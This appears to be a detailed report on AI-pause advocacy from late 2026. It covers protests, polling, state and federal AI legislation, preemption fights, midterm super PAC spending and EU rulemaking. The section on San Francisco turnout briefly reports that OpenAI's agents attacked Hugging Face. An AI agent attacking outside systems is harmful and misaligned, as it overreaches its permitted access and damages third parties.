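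ControlAI asks for less in Britain than it ultimately wants. Its *Campaign Statement*, which more than 100 parliamentarians support, warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but asks the government only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A licensing law could satisfy that request without prohibiting anything. The looser wording probably helped ControlAI win supporters from several parties.

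Pull the Plug cares more about who decides. Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, started it in late 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The group wants a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people hear evidence from experts and then make recommendations. Its demand would be met even if the assembly recommended against a pause, which it could well do.

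### How protest could lead to a pause

PauseAI UK expects AI progress, rather than its own campaigning, to persuade most of the public, because each person needs a certain amount of evidence before becoming worried and more capable models provide more of it. The group's job is to organise people who are worried, and it imagines two ways this could lead to a pause.

In one scenario, it becomes a lobby with 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about 20 of whom would contact each member of Parliament whenever AI came up. Twenty for each of the 650 members would take 13,000 volunteers. The model is the American sugar industry, whose supporters once kept a politician's phone ringing for five weeks. In the other scenario, a serious but survivable AI disaster frightens the public, a million people march through Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open treaty negotiations. The organisers would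 need a network ready before the disaster, since public attention might not last long.

Protest might also influence companies directly. In August 2025, PauseAI UK published a letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, criticising Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. Google had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The timing fits the group's view that the letter helped, but Google may have planned to give early access anyway.

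Protests can also help members of Congress who already favour restrictions. They can point to a crowd of constituents as a reason to act, which makes it harder for party leaders to call the idea eccentric. David Green, who helped organise a walkout in Boston in October, told Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) that polls showed growing concern, and that a "focused grassroots effort" had to bring that concern to politicians.

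### How many people have marched

The largest marches have drawn hundreds of people. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others marched past AI companies' offices in London. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak, while Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the day, including a discussion afterwards. In November, PauseAI UK marched in London again to demand a pause, and Yeni Şafak reported that "hundreds" took part.

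Turnout in San Francisco has varied widely. Trazzi claimed nearly 200 people joined Stop the AI Race's march on 21 March, but local television reported "dozens" (Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). Financial Express put the crowd on 11 July at about 400, while Hindustan Times, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, put it at over 200 (*Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices*). By coincidence, OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face that same day. The attack later became public, and in September Amodei and Altman called for slower progress, yet only about two dozen people gathered on 17 September, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. The organisers had called that march at short notice for a Thursday morning, so the low turnout doesn't show that interest had fallen.

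On 20 October, Irreplaceable held a national walkout across 50 cities and college campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had launched the organisation in August. About two dozen people came to the San Francisco rally. If every site had drawn as many, the national total would have been about 1,200.

PauseAI UK says attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. From 300 in February 2026, that trend would give about 700 by November, though "hundreds" is also consistent with no growth. At that rate, attendance would take nearly seven years from February to reach a million, later than all the AI Futures Project's median dates for the automated coder. The group's plan therefore depends on a disaster making the protests grow much faster.

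### Employees who support a ban

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the company and his former employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that the risk from present models was low, but he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes several other current and former researchers with similar fears. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an argument inside OpenAI over how fast the race can safely go.

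The employees who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill two weeks later included Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Speaking for himself, he told the Associated Press that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity", and that a ban on developing superintelligence would be a positive change. These endorsements go much further than the employees' letter in July, so its 1,200 signatories cannot be assumed to support the bill.

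Employees can do more than publicly support a pause, because frontier companies compete fiercely for a few thousand researchers. Marchers in September urged staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to quit and campaign for international limits, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). Mass resignations would slow a company, but one or two departures wouldn't. A safety researcher who leaves also can no longer challenge risky decisions from inside.

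So far, employees have visibly influenced protesters more than the other way round. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes a PauseAI volunteer who helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the recruitment page for the October walkout, opens with quotations from Hubinger, Coxon and other insiders. Insiders are useful to campaigners because a company can't easily dismiss its own researchers as ignorant of the technology.

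### What a broad coalition gains and loses

PauseAI UK says it and Pull the Plug brought equal numbers to the February march, so working together roughly doubled the crowd. Transformer found people there who worried about extinction, illustrators who thought AI companies had stolen their work, and many who mentioned data centres and water. Campaigners focused on extinction and those focused on present harms have often distrusted each other. Lurken thought both groups had good points and needed to unite to have any impact.

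The drawback is a less definite demand. The February coalition asked the government for both binding citizens' assemblies and a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). A minister could set up an assembly, claim to have listened to the marchers, and do nothing about the pause.

The October walkout was broader still, with partners including climate groups, a nurses' union, Women's March and Stop the AI Race. Organisers wanted new AI development to stop until the public had more say, a share of the economic benefits and stronger protections, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. The Florida students were mostly concerned about surveillance and software that rejects job applicants. In Denver, an organiser called for a statewide moratorium and rules for data centres,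 as Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reports. In Boston, the president of the state teachers' association wanted "educators, not ed-tech". Congress could satisfy most of these people without limiting the training of AI models.

PauseAI UK treats lost jobs, autonomous weapons and extinction as points on one scale, and hopes that people drawn in by the nearer dangers will start to worry about the worst one. A PauseAI campaign about jobs makes this link explicitly, warning that the research threatening people's work could also end in human extinction. PauseAI UK also believes its name protects it, because a group called PauseAI can't quietly drop the demand for a pause to please its allies.

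Parents' groups have had success with a narrower demand. Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026) describes their November rallies in seven American cities against Google's AI tools in schools. About a week earlier, Google had announced that it would turn those tools off for school systems unless administrators opted in. New York City has a one-year moratorium on generative AI for many younger pupils, and some parents want two years for every public school. A school district can grant this kind of pause by itself because it is the customer. Google can also accept it without slowing its research, which is partly why the parents' success is weak evidence of how the company would respond to a demand to stop training.

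### What people say when pollsters ask

Far more people support a pause in polls than join protests for one. In September, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal to temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, with support at 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. Because the question combined a pause with a ban, the result can't show how many people wanted only one of them.

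Figures are higher when the questions are vaguer. Sanders wrote in The Atlantic that 91% of Americans think AI needs guardrails and 73% fear it could threaten human survival, according to Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026). But someone who wants only better labels on AI-generated pictures could agree that AI needs guardrails, and someone can fear AI without believing a pause would help.

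Poll questions are more informative when they include a trade-off. In 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. This is strong support for accepting a slowdown as a side effect of safety rules, a position closer to Amodei's than to PauseAI's.

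Even polls about the same policy can get different results. After the 2023 open letter, YouGov found 69% support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. That spring, the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause and 25% would oppose one. Support might fall further if a question mentioned China or delayed medicines. A lawmaker can therefore be fairly confident that a pause wouldn't shock the public, but much less confident that voters would keep supporting it after hearing opponents' arguments.

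### Does protest work, and do extreme groups help?

It is hard to measure what a protest achieves, because people tend to march where opinion is already on their side. Andreas Madestam and colleagues got around this in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013) by comparing places where it rained on the day of the Tea Party's anti-tax rallies, 15 April 2009, with places that stayed dry. The dry places had larger rallies and gave Republicans more votes in the 2010 elections, which suggests that turnout itself can change politics. But those rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people, and one party wanted their votes. AI protests are far smaller, and both parties are divided over AI.

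Tactics matter as well. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow found that non-violent civil rights protests in the 1960s moved white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans. PauseAI UK rules out violence. Some activists have gone further than marching while remaining non-violent. Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, and Guido Reichstadter, who joined the March protest, held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic, according to Futurism.

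Researchers call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It may make moderate groups look reasonable or discredit them. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). They described fictional climate and animal rights groups to participants and found that a moderate group gained support when another group in its movement used extreme tactics, but not when the other group merely had an extreme goal. On this evidence, StopAI wouldn't make PauseAI look moderate just by demanding an end to the industry.

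A study of a real protest found a similar result. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway around London in 2022. In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), they report that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became slightly more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The finding may not apply well to AI, because Friends of the Earth was already famous, whereas few people could name a moderate AI safety group. Liking an organisation is also very different from supporting a law.

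Irreplaceable's own example is the campaign for a nuclear freeze. It says on its website that a million people filled Central Park in June 1982 and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". That campaign also asked two rivals to stop together, but neither government ever agreed to the freeze. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for one in 1983, and in 1987 the two countries signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles. The movement may have helped make that treaty possible, but the treaty was not the freeze it had demanded and came five years after its largest march.

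### The warning of a backlash

Leicht, who thinks a weak AI pause would be worse than none, worries about this kind of partial success. Climate activists, by contrast, can welcome almost any law that cuts emissions, even one passed for other reasons. Leicht expects moderate politicians to borrow the popular message about jobs and drop the warnings about catastrophe. Groups concerned about jobs or the environment also have larger constituencies than groups concerned about extinction, so they would win when the coalition had to compromise. He thinks safety campaigners might get restrictions on releasing models but none on what companies do with them internally.

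Some protesters also make it easier for opponents to dismiss them. At the July march, Trazzi led chants of expletives against Altman and Amodei, according to Financial Express, although his group needs both men to voluntarily make the promise it wants.

PauseAI UK replies that only deep public support can overcome industry lobbying, and that pressure for a pause also makes smaller useful laws more likely. It avoids party politics and tries to sound more measured than a typical campaign group. It is also campaigning for a British law that would make AI developers liable for harm, which it considers the most useful law the country could realistically pass soon. This partly answers Leicht, because the group can offer politicians a moderate measure it has chosen instead of leaving them to choose one.

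The reply is less convincing for the walkout coalition, which has not agreed on a smaller measure. If Congress offered help for displaced workers and a limit on data centres, many of the coalition's members could reasonably accept that instead of a freeze.

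## Influencing legislation: lobbying, preemption and elections

Protesters can make an idea popular, but legislators, governors and regulators decide the details, such as whether anyone gets the power to stop a training run. Groups can try to influence those details at each stage of making and implementing a law.

| Stage | What a group can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Publish research or a model law | Academics' advice to California's governor shaped SB 53 |
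| Drafting | Help a legislator write the bill | The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047 |
| Committee | Testify and ask for changes | Legislators weakened SB 1047 in committee after Anthropic objected |
| Amendment | Put pressure on the bill's author | A safety group ran advertisements in Lori Trahan's home state |
| Signature or veto | Lobby the governor or president | A trade group asked Connecticut's governor to veto an AI law, and he signed it |
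| Rulemaking | Comment on an agency's draft | A privacy group disputed the Federal Trade Commission's power over state laws |
| Enforcement | Sue, or report violations | xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it |

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, and from using it internally except to train it, test it or comply with the law. The bill could therefore have stopped a company from using a dangerous model for AI research.

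OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Anthropic offered to support it if legislators made changes, and in August 2024 they made several, dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to seek fines before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone was using them for something risky.

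Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener included all three in SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the new bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead, a much milder response than its opposition a year earlier. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

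| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to shut a model down completely | Yes | No |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Yes | No |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Yes | No |
| Check who is renting large amounts of computing | Yes | No |
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Report on risks from internal use | No separate duty | Yes |
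| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million |

Advocates lost every provision that could have stopped a model. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. In return, they got a law that took effect 15 months after the veto, and New York and Illinois passed similar ones. Illinois restored outside audits, so a weak first law doesn't always prevent a stronger one. But none of the three states has restored the shutdown duty.

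The failed bill may have helped the later one by making it look moderate. But Newsom might have signed a transparency bill in 2024 if Wiener had sent him one, so the sequence doesn't prove that asking for more first was the better tactic.

### Utah's HB 286

Utah's HB 286 was about as moderate as SB 53, but it failed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would have applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Some chatbot companies would also have needed a plan to protect children. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, used to work at Google.

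The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia has since said he withdrew it. Newsom's objections had given Wiener a basis for compromise, but the White House ruled one out from the start.

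Fiefia then ran for the state Senate and beat the sitting Republican senator in the June primary, 69.5% to 30.5%. Defying the White House on AI didn't end his career, but voters may have preferred him for other reasons. He plans to bring the bill back next year as a member of the Senate, where it died.

### The fight over preemption

The Utah letter was part of an effort by the Trump administration to limit state AI laws. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, matters to supporters of a pause because states have passed the only American laws specifically about frontier models. If Congress stopped states from regulating AI and passed only weak rules itself, advocates would have to start again at the federal level.

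Technology companies would rather follow one set of rules than 50. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argues more persuasively that smaller companies might leave a state if complying with its rules cost too much.

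The first big attempt at preemption was a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans in Congress put in a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it. Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, which directed the Justice Department to set up a team solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with rules deemed "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast.

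A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has repeatedly argued. But a lawsuit can put pressure on a state before a judge rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act. In May 2026, before any ruling, the state replaced the act with a law based on notices to the public. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado had already delayed the original law once, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason.

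In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, and its supporters said it would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level.

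Safety groups accepted parts of the draft but attacked its preemption clause. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the clause would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that his group had already begun advertising in Massachusetts, urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze, which they expected the industry to use in court to strike down other state measures.

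The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, narrowed the clause to risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan went much further and proposed floor preemption, which would leave in place state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. If the federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, a state could still require a report within 72 hours, but it couldn't allow 30 days. A state law with faster reports but weaker audits would be harder to classify, because someone would have to decide whether it was "more protective" overall.

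Trahan proposed this change 16 days after Democrats won the midterms and after months of pressure from safety groups and state lawmakers, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered most. Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, has not yet agreed to the change, according to Lau and colleagues. Without his support, the bill will have more trouble getting past a Republican president.

### Why blocking a bill is easier than passing one

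A bill's supporters have to win at every stage, while its opponents have to win only once. Suppose a bill needs six approvals, from committees, both chambers and the president, and has a 70% chance of getting each one. If the chances are independent, the bill becomes law about 12% of the time:

0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12

In the next Senate, Democrats will have 56 seats. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so even a united party will need four Republicans. If Trump vetoes the bill, its supporters will need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. An opponent can also win by delaying a bill until the session ends, or by offering to support it in exchange for a weaker text.

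The difficulty of passing laws has helped safety advocates too. Preemption by law also requires passing a bill, and opponents have stopped that so far. But blocking bills only preserves the current rules, which let companies keep training larger models. People who want a pause need a new law, so over time the difficulty of legislating hurts them more than it hurts the companies.

### Election money

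Companies and advocates also try to influence who writes the laws. AI developers, their executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

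Two networks of super PACs dominated election spending on AI policy. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override stricter state ones, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Neither campaigns for a pause, and both get much of their money from people who build or invest in AI.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known backers | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm ($50 million); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million to an affiliated non-profit, not for elections); Anthropic employees |
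| Total reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending for or against federal candidates | $37.3 million | $23.3 million by late October |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |

The totals and win rates come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Public First reported its own total. The figures for spending on federal candidates come from election filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. The totals are larger, probably because they include state races and issue advertising. Libnanews's *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026) warns against counting money twice. By mid-October, Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52 million, $47 million of it to other committees.

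The win rates are weak evidence of either network's influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, about 42% of it on one Democratic primary in New York.

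Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, ran in that race and lost. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. The industry can claim the result, but it can't easily claim that money decided the race, since Bores's supporters spent more.

The industry also lost some of its backing as a result of the victory. Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway said he wouldn't donate again. Public First's non-profit arm raised $20 million in ten days around the end of June, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

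The candidate Leading the Future spent the most on in the general election also lost. Its committees spent $5.2 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. One of those committees, Building the Future, spent $2.51 million, all of it on her, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Carson, who also co-founded Public First, called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That is hard to reconcile with 41 winners out of 48, even if many had safe seats.

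Winning candidates don't necessarily owe their seats to their views on AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's MAGA movement and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Candidates also don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

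The money may still buy access, which is most useful to a group trying to stop or weaken a bill. Advocates have also gained allies in the House, where Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's original AI law, won seats with Public First's help.

### Did AI decide the midterms?

In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres an important factor, but only 23% called them "crucial", while the other 33% said "major". *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that voters worried more about the economy, high fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. Still, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do more harm than good, which should encourage any politician who wants to regulate it.

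Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%. The link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic differences, but it is still a correlation. Some people may have turned against data centres because the Democrats they already liked had done so. Others may distrust large companies in general, which could affect both answers. Researchers could measure an effect by interviewing the same voters several times, or by comparing similar districts where only some candidates campaigned on AI.

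The size of the Democratic victory makes it harder to identify any single cause. Musk gave $486 million in the election, but only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026), which used filings from 3 December. Voters were unhappy about the economy and Trump, and many Republicans would have lost whatever they said about AI. The elections are therefore good evidence that supporting AI regulation is politically safe, but weak evidence that it wins seats.

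### What the new Congress plans

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats when the new Congress begins in January. They will probably start with investigations, which need neither Republican votes nor Trump's signature. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats and outside groups want to examine chip exports, Nvidia's relationship with the administration, and whether AI companies disclose safety incidents. Hearings on incidents could help supporters of a legal brake, because companies would have to explain publicly what went wrong and how quickly they stopped it.

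Democrats haven't agreed on who should write AI laws. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because they would lose influence over AI. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint House-Senate committee. He lost the party leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position.

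This dispute affects how advocates should work. With one committee, they could concentrate on a few members and staff who would learn the subject well. With several, a bill could stall in more places, but one hostile chair couldn't control everything. House special committees usually investigate and make recommendations without the power to send bills to the floor, so the existing committees would probably remain important either way.

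A bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has formed in the House, with more than two dozen members. One of its three leaders is Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. The caucus plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly after an AI incident. It has no formal power, but it could give advocates some of the Republican allies they badly need.

Nobody on a panel about preemption in Washington on 1 December was confident that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year, although Fiefia, Schruers and EPIC's director agree on little else. States may move sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments. They also won attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio, and attorneys general decide how strictly to enforce existing laws.

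### What American charities may do

Many groups that work on AI risk are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, these charities may not support or oppose any candidate for public office. They can lobby, but only to a limited extent.

A charity can choose a fixed spending limit instead of the vague default rule, which says lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of its activities. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable work each year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year could therefore spend

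$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000 = $250,000

on lobbying. No more than a quarter of the limit, $62,500 in this case, could go on urging the public to contact legislators.

These rules allow more than many charities realise. Under them, lobbying means taking a side on specific legislation. A charity can publish a balanced analysis of a bill, testify when a committee asks in writing, comment on an agency's draft rules or go to court without any of this counting towards its lobbying limit. It can also tell the public that AI development should pause, as long as it doesn't promote a particular bill or proposed law. But local ballot measures count as legislation, so a charity that campaigned for a data centre ban in November was lobbying.

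A charity that wants to do more can set up a separate organisation under section 501(c)(4), which can lobby without limit and do some election work. Its donors get no tax deduction, and it usually doesn't have to name them. The Center for AI Safety has a sister organisation of this kind, and Public First Action is also a 501(c)(4). A charity and its sister organisation must keep their money separate, because the charity can't pay for election work through its sister.

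### Openings in the European Union

Advocates in the EU can influence AI rules without waiting for a new law. The AI Act sets general duties for the most capable models and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups, helped draft the code over several rounds. Independent experts, including Bengio, led the work and published the final version in July 2025.

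The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A small group with technical knowledge can therefore have a large effect by proposing, for example, a precise description of when a company should stop training. Companies also had the advantage of separate workshops with the experts, and they could threaten not to sign the code, which Meta ultimately did not sign.

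The European Commission also invites public comments on guidelines and proposed laws, and it can change the Act's compute threshold without a new law. Citizens can petition for legislation if they collect a million signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries. The Commission must reply but can decline to propose a law. Advocates who want a legal brake might do better to focus on the Commission's existing power to order a dangerous model off the market. They could give it evidence and ask it to set out in advance when it would use that power.

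### Asking for a pause or for smaller powers

Campaigners with limited money and access have to decide whether to demand a full pause now or ask for incident reports, outside audits and emergency powers, which a government could later use to run a pause.

People who demand a pause can argue that asking for less doesn't reliably succeed. HB 286 wouldn't have let anyone stop anything, and the White House still called it unfixable. In California, advocates got a law only after giving up every provision that could have stopped a model. Legislators who pass a reporting law may also feel that they have dealt with AI and move on. If the automated coder arrives in 2027, there may be no time to pass a weak law first and a strong one later. A serious accident could also make Congress willing to act within days. It would then need a complete bill that experts had already examined, and campaigners can't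 prepare that bill, or prepare the public for it, without saying what they want.

Advocates of smaller powers can answer that a pause would fail without them. Enforcing a pause would require records of how companies use their chips, experienced auditors with legal access, and an official with clear authority to give orders. These take years to build and are useful even if a pause never happens. Bills to create them can also attract Republican votes, which any federal law will need for at least the next two years. Illinois's audits show that legislators sometimes build on an earlier law. On this view, a campaign that accepts nothing less than a pause could leave the government with no means of imposing one when the public demands it.

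Some groups can ask for a pause while others negotiate over audits. The two aims conflict when a weak bill would make a pause harder, for example by blocking stricter state laws or limiting the president's other powers. Groups that want a pause would then have reason to oppose a bill their allies had spent years writing.

The demands also overlap more than they used to. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked the new Congress for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That authority would be a legal brake, and its supporters are hard to dismiss as opponents of technology. But if the law defined deployment as public release, the authority would not cover a company's internal use of a model.
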